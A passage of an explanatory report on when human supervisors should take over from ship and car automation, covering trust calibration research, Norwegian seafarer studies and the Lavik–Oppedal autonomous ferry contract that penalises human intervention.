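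*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* measured the trust of 26 participants directly and found that it fluctuated in scenarios where an autonomous ship had to avoid a vessel approaching from the right. This supports Lee and See's argument that trust should be specific to the situation, and it suggests that a single questionnaire at the end of a voyage would miss much of this variation. The result does not show whether people will take the controls when their trust briefly drops.

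An EU-funded project on how operators detect and respond to faulty decisions by ship automation may provide more direct evidence. According to the project's description in CORDIS, the EU's research database, existing maritime evidence is scarce.

### What seafarers say, and what they do

Norwegian seafarers seem to trust the automation they already use much more than the autonomous ships they might meet in future, though the two kinds of trust were measured with quite different questions. Aalberg reports in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* that 2,016 bridge officers gave an average score of 4.08 out of 5 for trust in existing systems, while nearly 7,000 seafarers gave 2.19 for trust in increased autonomy. The first score came from questions about whether people could rely on the systems on board, and the second from questions about whether more automation and self-driving ships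 would make seafaring safer. An officer could sensibly rely on an autopilot and still think that removing the crew was a bad idea.

Officers who were more committed to their profession had less trust in future autonomy. Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), argues that their lower trust may partly reflect a worry that seamanship will matter less. If so, better sensors alone may not increase their trust.

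These officers might not take over too often in practice. Aalberg and colleagues spent nine days on three Norwegian ferry routes where the ships could cross automatically, and interviewed the crews. The system follows a set route and adjusts the speed, but doesn't avoid other ships. The crews gradually came to trust it as they saw it perform well, and sometimes relied on it too much.

Near the dock, an alarm signals the navigator to take over. If nobody does, the ferry makes an emergency stop and holds its position. In fog, some crews ignored the alarm so that the ferry would hold still while they studied their surroundings before docking.

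The automation handled the situation without the crews, and the pause may have made docking safer. But the crews were routinely using an emergency function and relying on it to stop the ferry every time. A company that checked only its alarm records would see a missed intervention, because the safety procedures told the crews to take over at any alarm.

Aalberg also found that some captains thought following the collision regulations to the letter could put them in danger. In some waters, ferries customarily wait for large cruise ships even when the ferry has priority, and the cruise ships' crews expect this. An autonomous ferry that did not wait might therefore need a person to intervene, even though its software was following the regulations. An expert who knew only the regulations could call that intervention unnecessary.

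Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis by Aalberg and Kongsvik of what 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships wrote about safe automation. Aalberg and Kongsvik used a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, and identified 12 themes. Many officers wanted people to stay on board with the power to override the automation. They also asked for backup systems, better training, easy-to-use controls and a gradual introduction with crews still on the ship. Others wanted to know who would evacuate the passengers or do the maintenance.

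Many officers were most concerned about what automation would do to their own skills, which surprised Aalberg. One complained that "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". The officers want the power to take control but fear losing the skill to use it. Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983.

The answers describe officers' worries and don't show how they would behave at a control desk. Only about half of the bridge officers in the survey wrote anything, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, reports that Aalberg has also worried about the opposite problem, that captains might hesitate to intervene if a ferry contract penalised them for it.

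### Can one person supervise several ships?

The industry expects one operator, or a small team, to supervise many ships eventually. Part of the appeal is cost, since a company that needs a full-time operator for every ship has mostly moved its crew ashore rather than reduced it. Christensen and colleagues say that most remote operation centres still assign one operator to each vessel, and they know of no published demonstration in realistic conditions that one person can reliably supervise several ships.

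In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people did worse with three ships than with one, which gives some reason for caution. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden University, divided 13 participants among groups watching one, three or six ships. With only four or five people in each group, the study is useful for trying out a display but far too small to set a safe limit on the number of ships per person.

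Current practice on inland waterways is more modest. Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew* quotes an operator with four vessels that people can navigate from shore. Each still has someone on the bridge to keep watch and warn the remote operator of anything unexpected. That person doesn't need a captain's qualification, and the arrangement lets the captain rest.

The number of ships matters partly because two may need help at once. Suppose each ship needs the operator once every four hours on average, at random times, and each problem takes 10 minutes. While an operator with three ships deals with one of them, there is about an 8% chance that another will need help. With six ships, the chance is about 19%. These numbers are invented, and real ships would often need help at the same time because fog or heavy traffic can affect several of them at once. Similarly, the San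 Francisco power cut caused several of Waymo's cars to need help at once.

Unneeded interventions also do more harm when one person supervises several ships. If our operator with six ships takes over unnecessarily and spends 20 minutes on a problem instead of 10, the chance that another ship alerts the operator in the meantime rises to about 34%. An operator with one ship can intervene too readily without doing much harm, at least on open water, but an operator with six who does so could miss a needed intervention on another ship.

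A ship that could keep itself safe for a few minutes would be much easier to supervise from shore. Christensen and colleagues built a system that does this with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images as well as text. Ordinary navigation software can detect a boat but may not recognise that it is on fire, or that a flag means there are divers in the water. When something unusual appears, the model either keeps the ship where it is or picks a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has checked for clear water. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

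In a test on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds were almost as good at scene understanding as slower ones, and in scenes with a fire, the system kept the ship further away. A trial on the water covered the whole sequence, from the alert to the operator taking control, but used only one vessel.

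## The Lavik–Oppedal ferry contract, which penalises human intervention

The E39, a trunk road in western Norway, crosses the Sognefjord by ferry between Lavik and Oppedal. The crossing is 5.6 km long and takes 20 minutes (HAV Group, 2024). HAV Group is supplying the automation for four new ferries on the route. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration (Statens vegvesen), which buys the service, wants these ferries to cross and dock by themselves. Its contract with the ferry company Fjord1 sets targets for how often they must do so without human help, with penalties if Fjord1 misses them.

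### What Fjord1 agreed to

The contract runs for eight years from 1 September 2026, and the parties can extend it by up to three years. Fjord1 (2024) announced that the contract covers automating 23 functions, which together should let the ferries run their timetable by themselves. People in an onshore control centre will monitor the ferries and be able to steer them remotely.

Aarset gives the targets:

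| | From 2027 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures without human intervention | At least 10% | At least 80% |
| Consecutive days without human intervention | 5 | 20 |

Penalties for missing the targets can reach NOK 240 million, and Fjord1 must log every manual override.

Statens vegvesen's tender rules for the contract, *Konkurransegrunnlag Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik-Oppedal* (2024), allotted 60 of 100 points to price, 30 to automation and 10 to feasibility. Statens vegvesen scored automation partly on keeping human intervention to a minimum, and also on how robust the system seemed and how soon it would be ready. A bidder whose automation scored 20% below the best in every area lost six points, as many as a bidder whose price was 10% above the lowest.

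Bidders also filled in a form committing them to have particular functions working on each ferry by 1 January of a given year. The winner faces sanctions if it breaks those commitments.

### Why the Administration wanted it

The Administration began planning in 2021. In its invitation to the industry, *Dialogkonferanse om digitalisering og automatisering av driften av riksveiferjesambandet Lavik-Oppedal* (Statens vegvesen, 2021), it reported that companies expected automation to make ferries safer, cleaner and cheaper to run. It wanted advances that were too large for companies to try under an ordinary contract but small enough to achieve under this one. In the conference programme, *Digitalisering og automatisering av ferjedriften* (Statens vegvesen, 2021), it asked which innovations would happen anyway and which needed the buyer to set requirements or share the risk. Neither document discusses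 penalties for intervention.

The Administration had used its buying power this way before. The *Ampere*, the world's first fully electric car ferry, started on this route in 2015, and nearly all new Norwegian ferries are now electric. Dag Hole, who heads the Administration's ferry department, compared automation with zero-emission ferries when the automation contract was signed.

But a captain rarely has a safety reason to stop using a battery. The person on watch may have to override the automation the buyer paid for, at short notice and without being sure it has failed.

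### The new ferries are late

Fjord1 took over the route on 1 September 2026 without any of the four new ferries. All four were originally due by mid-2026, according to The Motorship's *Fjord1 to operate four autonomous ferries on domestic service*.

Some reports suggest that they arrived long before that. The Motorship's *Integrated systems power autonomous ferry rollout* (2026) and Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* describe four completed deliveries. Both base this on the launch of the third and fourth ferries, and seem to count the launch as delivery. After a launch puts the hull in the water, the shipyard still has to finish the ship, test it and hand it over.

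Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026), a more recent and more specific article published on 28 August, reports that the ferries were delayed at the Tersan shipyard in Türkiye and that Fjord1 expected them in the autumn. Until they are ready, two ferries from the previous operator, Norled, and two from Fjord1's fleet will run the service. Fjord1 plans to test the new ferries and bring them into service one at a time. It is unclear whether any had arrived by early December.

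The first targets apply in 2027, so Fjord1 may have little time for testing unless the Administration relaxes them. HAV Group planned to introduce automatic crossing and docking in 2027 but autonomous navigation only in 2028. If the ferries can't avoid other vessels by themselves until 2028, people will have to step in whenever another vessel is in the way, and going five days without an intervention would depend on light traffic as well as good software.

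### The case against penalising intervention

Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, a professor of interaction design at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, object that the penalties could make people hesitate when they should step in. They expect crews to act when the danger is clear. Aalberg worries more about uncertain situations, in which an operator only feels that "something is not right". An operator who knows that each override is logged and may cost the company money could wait a little longer to see what happens.

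Nobody has yet observed crews working under these targets, so this is a prediction. Aalberg's closest evidence is that existing ferry contracts influence crews, for example when they decide whether to speed up slightly to stay on schedule. Captains might resist the pressure more firmly when a collision is possible, but in doubtful situations they don't know whether one is, and usually nothing will happen if they wait.

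The penalty falls on Fjord1, so its effect on officers depends largely on how the company treats them. If a manager asks an officer to justify every override, the officer will feel some pressure even if their pay never changes. Aalberg expects frequent interventions to have consequences for both the company and the crew.

Alsos adds that operators lose their skill at manual control without practice. Aalberg points out that accidents are especially likely when control passes from automation to a person. This is a good reason to train operators, but also to avoid unneeded takeovers. On the *Crown Princess*, the officer who took over from the automatic steering caused the injuries.

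### How a fine changes the decision

The intervention threshold shows how strong the effect could be. A fine for every override, needed or not, adds to the cost of stepping in. Someone who takes it into account will step in only when the chance of failure, p, is high enough that

p > (cost of an unneeded intervention + fine) ÷ (cost of an unneeded intervention + cost of a miss)

Suppose an unneeded override causes NOK 10,000 worth of delay, and a missed failure does NOK 10 million of damage because the ferry hits the quay. These amounts and the fines below are invented:

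| Fine per override | Risk at which stepping in becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,001 |
| NOK 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| NOK 90,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| NOK 990,000 | About 1 in 10 |

At a risk of 1 in 200, leaving the ferry alone causes NOK 50,000 of damage on average, while stepping in costs slightly less than NOK 10,000, so stepping in is clearly better. But with a fine of NOK 90,000 for stepping in, someone who weighed the company's money like any other cost would leave the ferry alone.

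The contract penalises Fjord1 for missing targets, and Aarset doesn't report a set fine for each override. An override's financial effect could therefore vary a great deal. Even in 2034, people can step in on one departure in five and still meet the 80% target. If Fjord1 is well within that limit, one more override adds no penalty.

The target for consecutive days is much harder to meet, because a single override ends the run. Suppose the ferries make 100 departures a day in total, all covered by the target, and people intervene in one departure in 1,000. A given five-day period then has a 61% chance of passing without an override, but a 20-day period has only a 14% chance. The company can try again during the year, but the pressure not to intervene will grow towards the end of a successful run.

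If a run were on its last day, with no time left for another attempt and a penalty of NOK 1 million for missing the target, the company would pay the penalty after either an intervention or a crash. With the same costs as before, it would save money by not intervening unless the risk of a crash was above about 1 in 11. Few captains would knowingly accept that risk. They are more likely to give way to the pressure not to intervene when the risk is 1 in 200, which might feel like only a mild doubt.

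### What the buyer needs to know

There is a good case for some penalty. The Administration pays Fjord1 a fixed amount and keeps the ticket revenue, so while a crew is on board anyway, the company has little commercial reason to use the automation. It could win the contract with ambitious promises and then have its captains steer as usual. This would be unfair to bidders who promised less, and the Administration would have paid for automation without finding out whether it works.

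Frequent takeovers also make it hard to tell what the ferry would have done alone, as they do with Waymo's test cars. An uninterrupted crossing shows that the automation could complete it. And some officers intervene too readily, as several did in the Norwegian simulator experiment. A small penalty might discourage this, but it would also discourage officers who already wait too long from intervening.

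A run of 20 days without intervention is limited evidence that a ferry can operate without a supervisor. At 100 departures a day, it comes to 2,000 crossings. Automation that needed help once in every 670 crossings, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing the run without help. At that rate it would need help about 55 times a year, which is far too often for a ferry without a supervisor. A log of a whole year's crossings would be much more informative, especially if it included the weather and traffic each time.

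To judge the automation, the Administration needs to know how often the system would have failed without human intervention. The number of overrides is a poor substitute because it also depends on how cautious the crews are. Independent reviewers could replay each override, as Waymo does, and count it against the target only if the ferry would have failed or if the person had no reasonable cause for doubt. One seafarer in the survey reported by Norwegian SciTech News wanted "competent external parties with a critical view of the companies' proposals", who would be well suited to this task.

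The Administration may already exempt overrides made for safety. The tender rules refer to section 5.5 of the contract and a separate annex for the sanctions, and neither those rules nor Aarset's article mentions an exemption. This is the most important open question about the contract, because a clear exemption that crews trusted would resolve much of Aalberg and Alsos's objection. An exemption would also give Fjord1 a reason to label every override a safety measure, so someone outside the company would have to check those labels.

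If a ferry can stop and hold its position, like the automated ones Aalberg studied, a person in doubt could also stop it without risking a penalty, provided this doesn't count as an intervention. Stopping would be less useful if another vessel were about to hit the ferry.

The loss of skill is easier to prevent. Even the 2034 target leaves a fifth of departures for manual practice, or 20 a day in the example. Bastø Fosen, another Norwegian ferry company, planned to require its crews to make regular manual crossings after it introduced automatic ones, according to Kongsberg's *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI*. Fjord1 could do the same outside its 20-day runs. But steering a routine crossing from start to finish is poor practice for taking over halfway through, when the automation has just put the ferry in a bad position, so crews would need a simulator to practise such takeovers.

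### The international code for autonomous ships

The IMO's new safety code for cargo ships doesn't apply to Lavik–Oppedal, because these ferries carry passengers. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists the code as resolution MSC.595(111). The committee was due to start work in December 2026 on a framework for trying out the voluntary code, and the IMO expects to adopt the binding version by July 2030. gCaptain (2026) calls this a tight timetable for an industry whose rules usually take decades to change.

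Autonomous ships have so far relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual countries, and the Lavik–Oppedal ferries are going through a process of this kind. The Norwegian Maritime Authority had to approve each bidder's preliminary design before the bidder could submit a final offer, and the winner must carry out further hazard and failure analyses. A company can't meet its automation targets by using a system that the authority hasn't approved.

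Under the code, supervisors should be able to override the system, and the master stays responsible. The ferry contract also allows overrides but may make them expensive, so a ship's officer could be reluctant to use an override that works.

The IMO strongly emphasises risk assessment in the code. An assessment limited to the equipment would miss this reluctance to intervene, so assessments should also cover the consequences of an override for the company and the officer. Alsos warns that the shipping industry tends to blame the captain even when technology or the organisation contributed to an accident. If the IMO extends the master's responsibility under the code to passenger ships, a captain who did not intervene because it would interrupt a 20-day run could still be held responsible for the collision.

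## Experiments on matching trust to what the automation can do

The Lavik–Oppedal contract discourages human intervention by making it expensive. Most researchers have instead tried to give supervisors a more accurate idea of what the automation can do. A supervisor who knew this at every moment would step in when the automation was likely to fail and otherwise leave it alone, so missed and unneeded interventions would both become rarer.

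### How trust follows capability

Lee and See say that trust must match the automation's capability, change enough when that capability changes (resolution), and apply to the right function at the right moment (specificity). If the automation ranges from very poor to excellent but a driver's trust stays between 60 and 70 out of 100, resolution is low, and trust matches capability only when the automation happens to be mediocre. For a BlueCruise driver, specificity would mean trusting the car to slow down behind moving traffic but not to stop for a stationary car at 70 mph.

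People can judge automation by its record, how it works or what its designers built it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. In experiments by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly before it had much of a record. A carmaker's advertising could easily have the same effect.

After a fault, trust falls gradually, most at first and then by smaller and smaller amounts, and it also takes time to recover. Lee and Moray modelled this with an equation in which events matter less the longer ago they happened. The equation explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

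When a driver's trust adjusts slowly, it can cause over-reliance and later make excessive intervention more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the driver's trust closes 10% of the gap to the car's true capability every minute. On a clear motorway, trust and capability are both 100. The car then enters roadworks, where its capability drops to 40. After three minutes, the driver's trust has fallen only to 84, so they still rely on the car far too much. If the roadworks end at that point, capability returns to 100 while trust is still 84, and the driver may take over needlessly.

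Supervisors who take over also can't see whether the automation has improved, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a faulty system becomes reliable. Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow over time. Displaying what the automation would have done while the person was steering might help those who start out doubtful.

### Why average trust scores don't show calibration

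Suppose that three drivers rate their trust in the same car out of 100:

| | Clear motorway | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car deserves | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Driver A's trust | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Driver B's trust | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Driver C's trust | 45 | 95 | 70 |

All three would score the same on a questionnaire at the end of the trip, although A is perfectly calibrated and C's trust is the reverse of what it should be. Averaging over people causes the same problem, because a group in which half trust the car too much and half too little can look calibrated. Ventura and colleagues argue that a useful intervention has to help people recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adjust their reliance to match, not just raise or lower their average trust.

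Researchers therefore often measure reliance, which is how people act. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the usual test, in which experimenters change how trustworthy the system is and record how often people go along with it. The experimenters need to know the right answer. In a simulator they do, because they decide when the automation fails. On the road, they would have to replay each takeover to find it, as Waymo does.

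In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), 16 people drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with several sets of roadworks. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked, and the experimenters promised them $5 for finishing without an accident or traffic violation. The automation could complete the whole route without a mistake, but the participants didn't know this. Switching it off for fear of a crash was therefore an unneeded intervention, though it may have been a reasonable one.

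Jeevanandam and Jain modelled each driver's trust from one second to the next as

next trust = a × current trust + b × roadworks + c

where "roadworks" is 1 inside the roadworks and 0 elsewhere, and a, b and c differ from driver to driver. They used similar equations for perceived risk and mental workload. In the model, drivers keep the automation on if their trust is high enough, if the risk seems low enough, or if they are busy enough to want the help. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for when they used the automation. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because nobody had a second task to do.

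An experiment in which the automation never fails can't show whether people would miss a necessary intervention. Most of the experiments on correcting trust do end with a failure and measure how well people respond, but they provide little evidence of how often people would take over unnecessarily.

### Showing that the system is unsure

A car could display how confident its software is, so that the driver knows when to pay more attention. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple version in a simulator. All the drivers had other tasks to do, and some saw a symbol of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before a crash if nothing changes). They also knew more about how the automation could fail, yet trusted it more, so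 in this experiment higher trust accompanied safer driving.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers seven bars instead of a face. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but still took over faster. This is the best sign in these experiments that a display can improve supervision in both directions, because drivers spent less effort watching when they didn't need to and responded faster when they had to take over. However, neither result measures how often drivers took over unnecessarily.

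Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested a heartbeat display in a simulated Level 3 car. The display showed 50 beats per minute when drivers could see for more than a kilometre and 140 when thick fog cut visibility to about 90 metres, and it flashed red for half a second when the rate went up. The 34 participants practised for 30 to 40 minutes, then spent about 20 minutes searching for shapes on a tablet while the car drove. The automation failed once, with a takeover request seven seconds before a collision.

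Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty. They also had a higher workload and did worse at the search task, because they had one more thing to watch. The display reduced late interventions but also limited drivers' freedom to do something else, which is the main attraction of a Level 3 car.

In this simulator, the displayed uncertainty always matched the fog. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and the estimate can be low even when the car is making a mistake, as it was when Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles. A low heartbeat would then encourage the driver to look away. Uncertainty displays should therefore help most with conditions that engineers know to be difficult, such as fog, and least with faults they haven't found.

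### Explaining decisions and warning about limits

Some drivers get too little out of automation because they don't trust it. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) reports a simulator study in which supporting drivers' situation awareness, or their knowledge of what is happening around the car and what is about to happen, helped with this problem. The participants were 26 years old on average and had never used advanced safety features. The study suggests that information can reduce disuse, but performance on a second task while the car drives is only indirect evidence of whether people would take over needlessly, and it doesn't show whether they would notice a failure.

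Omeiza and colleagues (2025) found that very specific explanations of a car's actions could expose its errors and make people more anxious without making them feel safer, according to Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. The anxiety may be justified if the errors are dangerous. But a passenger or driver who is told about every small misreading could start to intervene over ones that never affect the car's path. The Norwegian ship simulator experiment showed that people's feeling of understanding is a poor measure of whether an explanation worked.

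The other obvious remedy is to tell people in advance what the automation can't do. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with real cars on a track. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did nothing to avoid. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and some got reminders during the drive if they stopped supervising.

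The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they expected it to deal with the object. All those who crashed had high trust in the automation. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act.

Drivers therefore still missed many necessary interventions despite advance warnings. The warnings might do more to prevent unnecessary interventions. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they saw it make mistakes. Someone who expects small mistakes is less likely to overreact to the first one. The track experiments couldn't test this because they ended with an object that every driver needed to avoid.

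### Letting people experience failures

Drivers can dismiss an instruction more easily than a failure they have experienced. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) describe a study by Radlmayr and colleagues (2018). Drivers whose automation had worked every time braked later when they had to take over than drivers whose automation had worked half the time.

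Experiencing failures thus reduced late interventions, but no company could sell a car that fails half the time, and a driver of such a car would be right to take over constantly. Training could safely show people a few failures in a simulator. The benefit would probably fade, since trust recovers after a fault goes away and drivers would see the automation work on their next thousand trips.

The kind of failure also matters. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), drivers faced eight takeover situations, such as a deer ahead or a bus braking suddenly. One group received a correct takeover request every time. In another group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false alarms. In the last group, the car failed to issue those four requests. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had shown that false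 alarms and misses both lower trust.

The same fall in trust could lead to opposite mistakes, which a trust score would not distinguish. Drivers who have had false alarms may respond more slowly to the next request, which makes missed interventions more likely. Drivers whose car stayed silent when it should have asked for help may watch the road more closely and take over without being asked. They would miss fewer necessary interventions but make more unnecessary ones.

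People's stated trust also changes faster than their behaviour. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, first led 42 participants to trust a system either too much or too little. The participants then watched 30 videos of takeover situations in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. In both groups, stated trust quickly followed the system's accuracy, but behaviour still depended on whether participants had started with too much or too little trust. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that experience had corrected both groups. Watching videos is very different from driving, and people with something at stake might adjust more quickly or more slowly.

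Experience with one function may also affect trust in another. Feng points out that a pleasant conversation with the car after a failed manoeuvre could restore the driver's acceptance before the driving has improved. Researchers would need to vary the quality of the conversation and the driving separately to find out how often this happens. As cars converse better, drivers may find it harder to judge the driving separately from the conversation.

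### Messages that depend on a person's trust

If some people trust too much and others too little, the same message can't be right for everyone. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for AI systems that estimates both the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness while the person is using it. It then calculates

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the system displays a warning against overtrust and prompts its language model accordingly. If the gap is equally far below zero, the system uses messages for undertrust. Designers can choose a smaller threshold where mistakes would be more dangerous, but people will then receive more messages.

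The car has to estimate both the driver's trust and its own trustworthiness accurately. Suppose the driver's trust is 0.6, the car's actual trustworthiness is 0.5, and the car sends a message only when the two differ by more than 0.2. The gap is 0.1, so the driver should get no message. If the car wrongly estimates its trustworthiness at 0.9, the gap becomes −0.3, and the car encourages a driver who already trusts it slightly too much to trust it more.

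Research on physiological measures aims to estimate drivers' trust without interrupting them. Jeevanandam and Jain can fit their model to one person from about eight minutes of driving. Neither line of work has yet shown that choosing messages based on estimated trust reduces over-reliance or excessive intervention in a car. The messages would have to be tested in sessions that mix real failures with situations the automation can handle, because a system that only warned against overtrust would look excellent if the car always failed.

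### What drivers say about their own trust

Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) held 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of its Full Self-Driving. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the interviews showed persistent gaps between how safe drivers felt and how much trust the systems deserved. Some drivers knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel. Others used the automation in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or didn't know its limits.

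These problems call for different remedies. A clearer display could help a driver who doesn't know where the system stops working, but not one who knows the rules and has decided to ignore them. Nordhoff and colleagues attribute much of the late intervention to the fact that drivers can't see how the car makes decisions. Interviews are good evidence that drivers experience this, but they can't establish how much it delays them or what share of Tesla drivers behave this way.

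Chu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers who supervised automated cars for a living. These drivers steered or braked in anticipation, took over early and relied on colleagues' advice about what the cars were likely to get wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as coping with defective software rather than a preference. Many of these takeovers may have turned out to be unnecessary, but they were hardly excessive given how unpredictable the software was. They can also hide the software's faults from the company, as Stilgoe (2020) argued about such workarounds in general.

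### Transparency on autonomous ships

Ship designers also hope that better displays will lead to better-judged interventions. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, searched four databases for work on autonomous ships published between 2015 and March 2025. They found 213 records and had 100 studies left after removing 98 duplicates and 15 papers outside the subject.

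According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the unsafe human actions occur during handovers and emergencies. They propose a system that estimates the operator's state and adjusts how much it explains, so that a busy operator doesn't have to read a long justification. The system might show how close another ship will pass, the collision rule the software is applying, and its planned manoeuvre. They expect this to make takeovers faster and safer.

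The review is more useful as a survey of designs and measurements than as evidence that transparency works. Its 100 papers cover subjects as different as sensors, interfaces and regulation, so the total gives little indication of how many tested whether a display changed what operators did. A better explanation may also make a bad plan more convincing to an operator, so ship researchers need to include both good and bad plans, as the Norwegian simulator experiment did.

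A planned European project comes closer to a direct test. Its CORDIS description sets out three phases in a realistic bridge simulator. Participants first navigate by hand to set a baseline, then supervise an autonomous passage in which the ship makes a decision designed to be flawed. Some then receive training in trust calibration. The project will compare ship's officers with people with technical training but no background at sea.

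The researchers hope to produce thresholds for when to override the automation and a written procedure modelled on night orders, the instructions a captain leaves for the officers on watch, which could be very practical. But if the training comes only after the flawed decision, the researchers will need another flawed decision to find out whether it helped. By then, all the participants will know that the ship can make mistakes, so the researchers will have to compare the trained participants with people who saw the first flaw but received no training. The rest of the passage should also be long enough to show who takes over even when the ship's plan is sound.

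### Steering together or taking turns

All these methods assume that either the person or the automation is in control at any moment. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank called this traded control and contrasted it with shared control, in which both work on the same task at once. In a car with shared steering, a motor applies a gentle force to the wheel. The driver can follow it or push against it without switching it off. Lane-keeping assistance in many cars is a basic form of shared control.

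In the debate published by De Winter and colleagues, Abbink argues for shared control for as long as drivers remain responsible. Drivers feel the automation's steering through their hands, so they should notice its limits without interpreting a display. In a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing the steering stayed in the lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road.

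De Winter replies that sensor failures just before a bend are rare, and that shared steering improves ordinary driving only a little. Shared steering may also encourage people to drive faster. In one simulator experiment, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with it and 105.7 km/h without it. If the driver and the software steer towards different lanes, they push against each other.

His strongest evidence comes from a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) of emergency steering around a pedestrian. In some trials the automation steered correctly, and in others it steered into oncoming traffic or did nothing. With traded control, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver couldn't interfere. De Winter used the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in 1%:

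| Design | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Traded control | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

Most of the extra collisions under shared control happened when the automation was right and the driver didn't steer well enough. De Winter estimates that traded control would still do better if the automation were right only 75% of the time. But the 99% figure is an assumption, and the comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, so it doesn't test whether a driver who has handed over control for an hour will notice that something is wrong.

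Stronger guidance protects the car better from the driver's mistakes but makes the automation's mistakes harder to correct. Removing the driver prevents useful interventions as well as faulty ones. No motor setting can avoid this trade-off unless the car can detect whether the driver or the automation is right, in which case it would have little need for a driver.

Shared control does have an advantage when the driver wants only a small change. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) had a car drive uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off and left them to steer. Drivers with shared control could nudge the car further away without switching the automation off, although they felt the wheel resist. They preferred this to traded control. An unneeded nudge is much less disruptive than an unneeded takeover, so it makes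 sense for drivers to nudge even when they have less reason to doubt the automation.

Petermeijer's proposed compromise, which he presents as a hypothesis, is to trade control where the surroundings are simple and the car can give plenty of notice, and to share it where limits are unclear and a driver might have to act at once. In 2022 the three also expected automation to improve, making more places suitable for traded control. Robotaxis have since shown that cars can drive in busy cities without anyone at the wheel, but this doesn't settle whether control should be traded or shared in cars that still need a driver.

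### Should safety depend on vigilance at all?

The most serious objection to all this work on trust is that even someone with appropriate trust, who divides their attention as well as possible, can miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere when it happens. Kunze and colleagues cite Moray and Inagaki for this argument.

Suppose a supervisor correctly judges that a very reliable ship needs a 10-second check once a minute and spends the other 50 seconds on other work. A failure that leaves 20 seconds to respond will be noticed too late if it starts during the first 30 of those 50 seconds. Half of all such failures would therefore lead to missed interventions, even if the supervisor reacted instantly at every check. More reliable automation justifies longer gaps between checks, so a larger share of the remaining failures will fall inside those gaps.

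An alarm can prompt the person to re-engage, but only if the automation detects its own failure. Victor and colleagues conclude that engineers should either design automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay active. Cameras that check drivers' eyes don't meet the second condition, since many of the drivers in the track experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle.

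Trust calibration matters because millions of people already drive Level 2 cars, which rely on them to supervise the automation. Trust clearly affects how these people respond, because only high-trust drivers crashed in the track experiments, and the uncertainty displays led to safer takeovers. Calibrated trust helps people make decisions when they have time to spare, such as whether to switch the automation on in fog or when to put down a phone. But it is a poor safeguard against a silent failure that leaves only a few seconds to respond, and the experiments give no reason to think that a better display or more training would change this.

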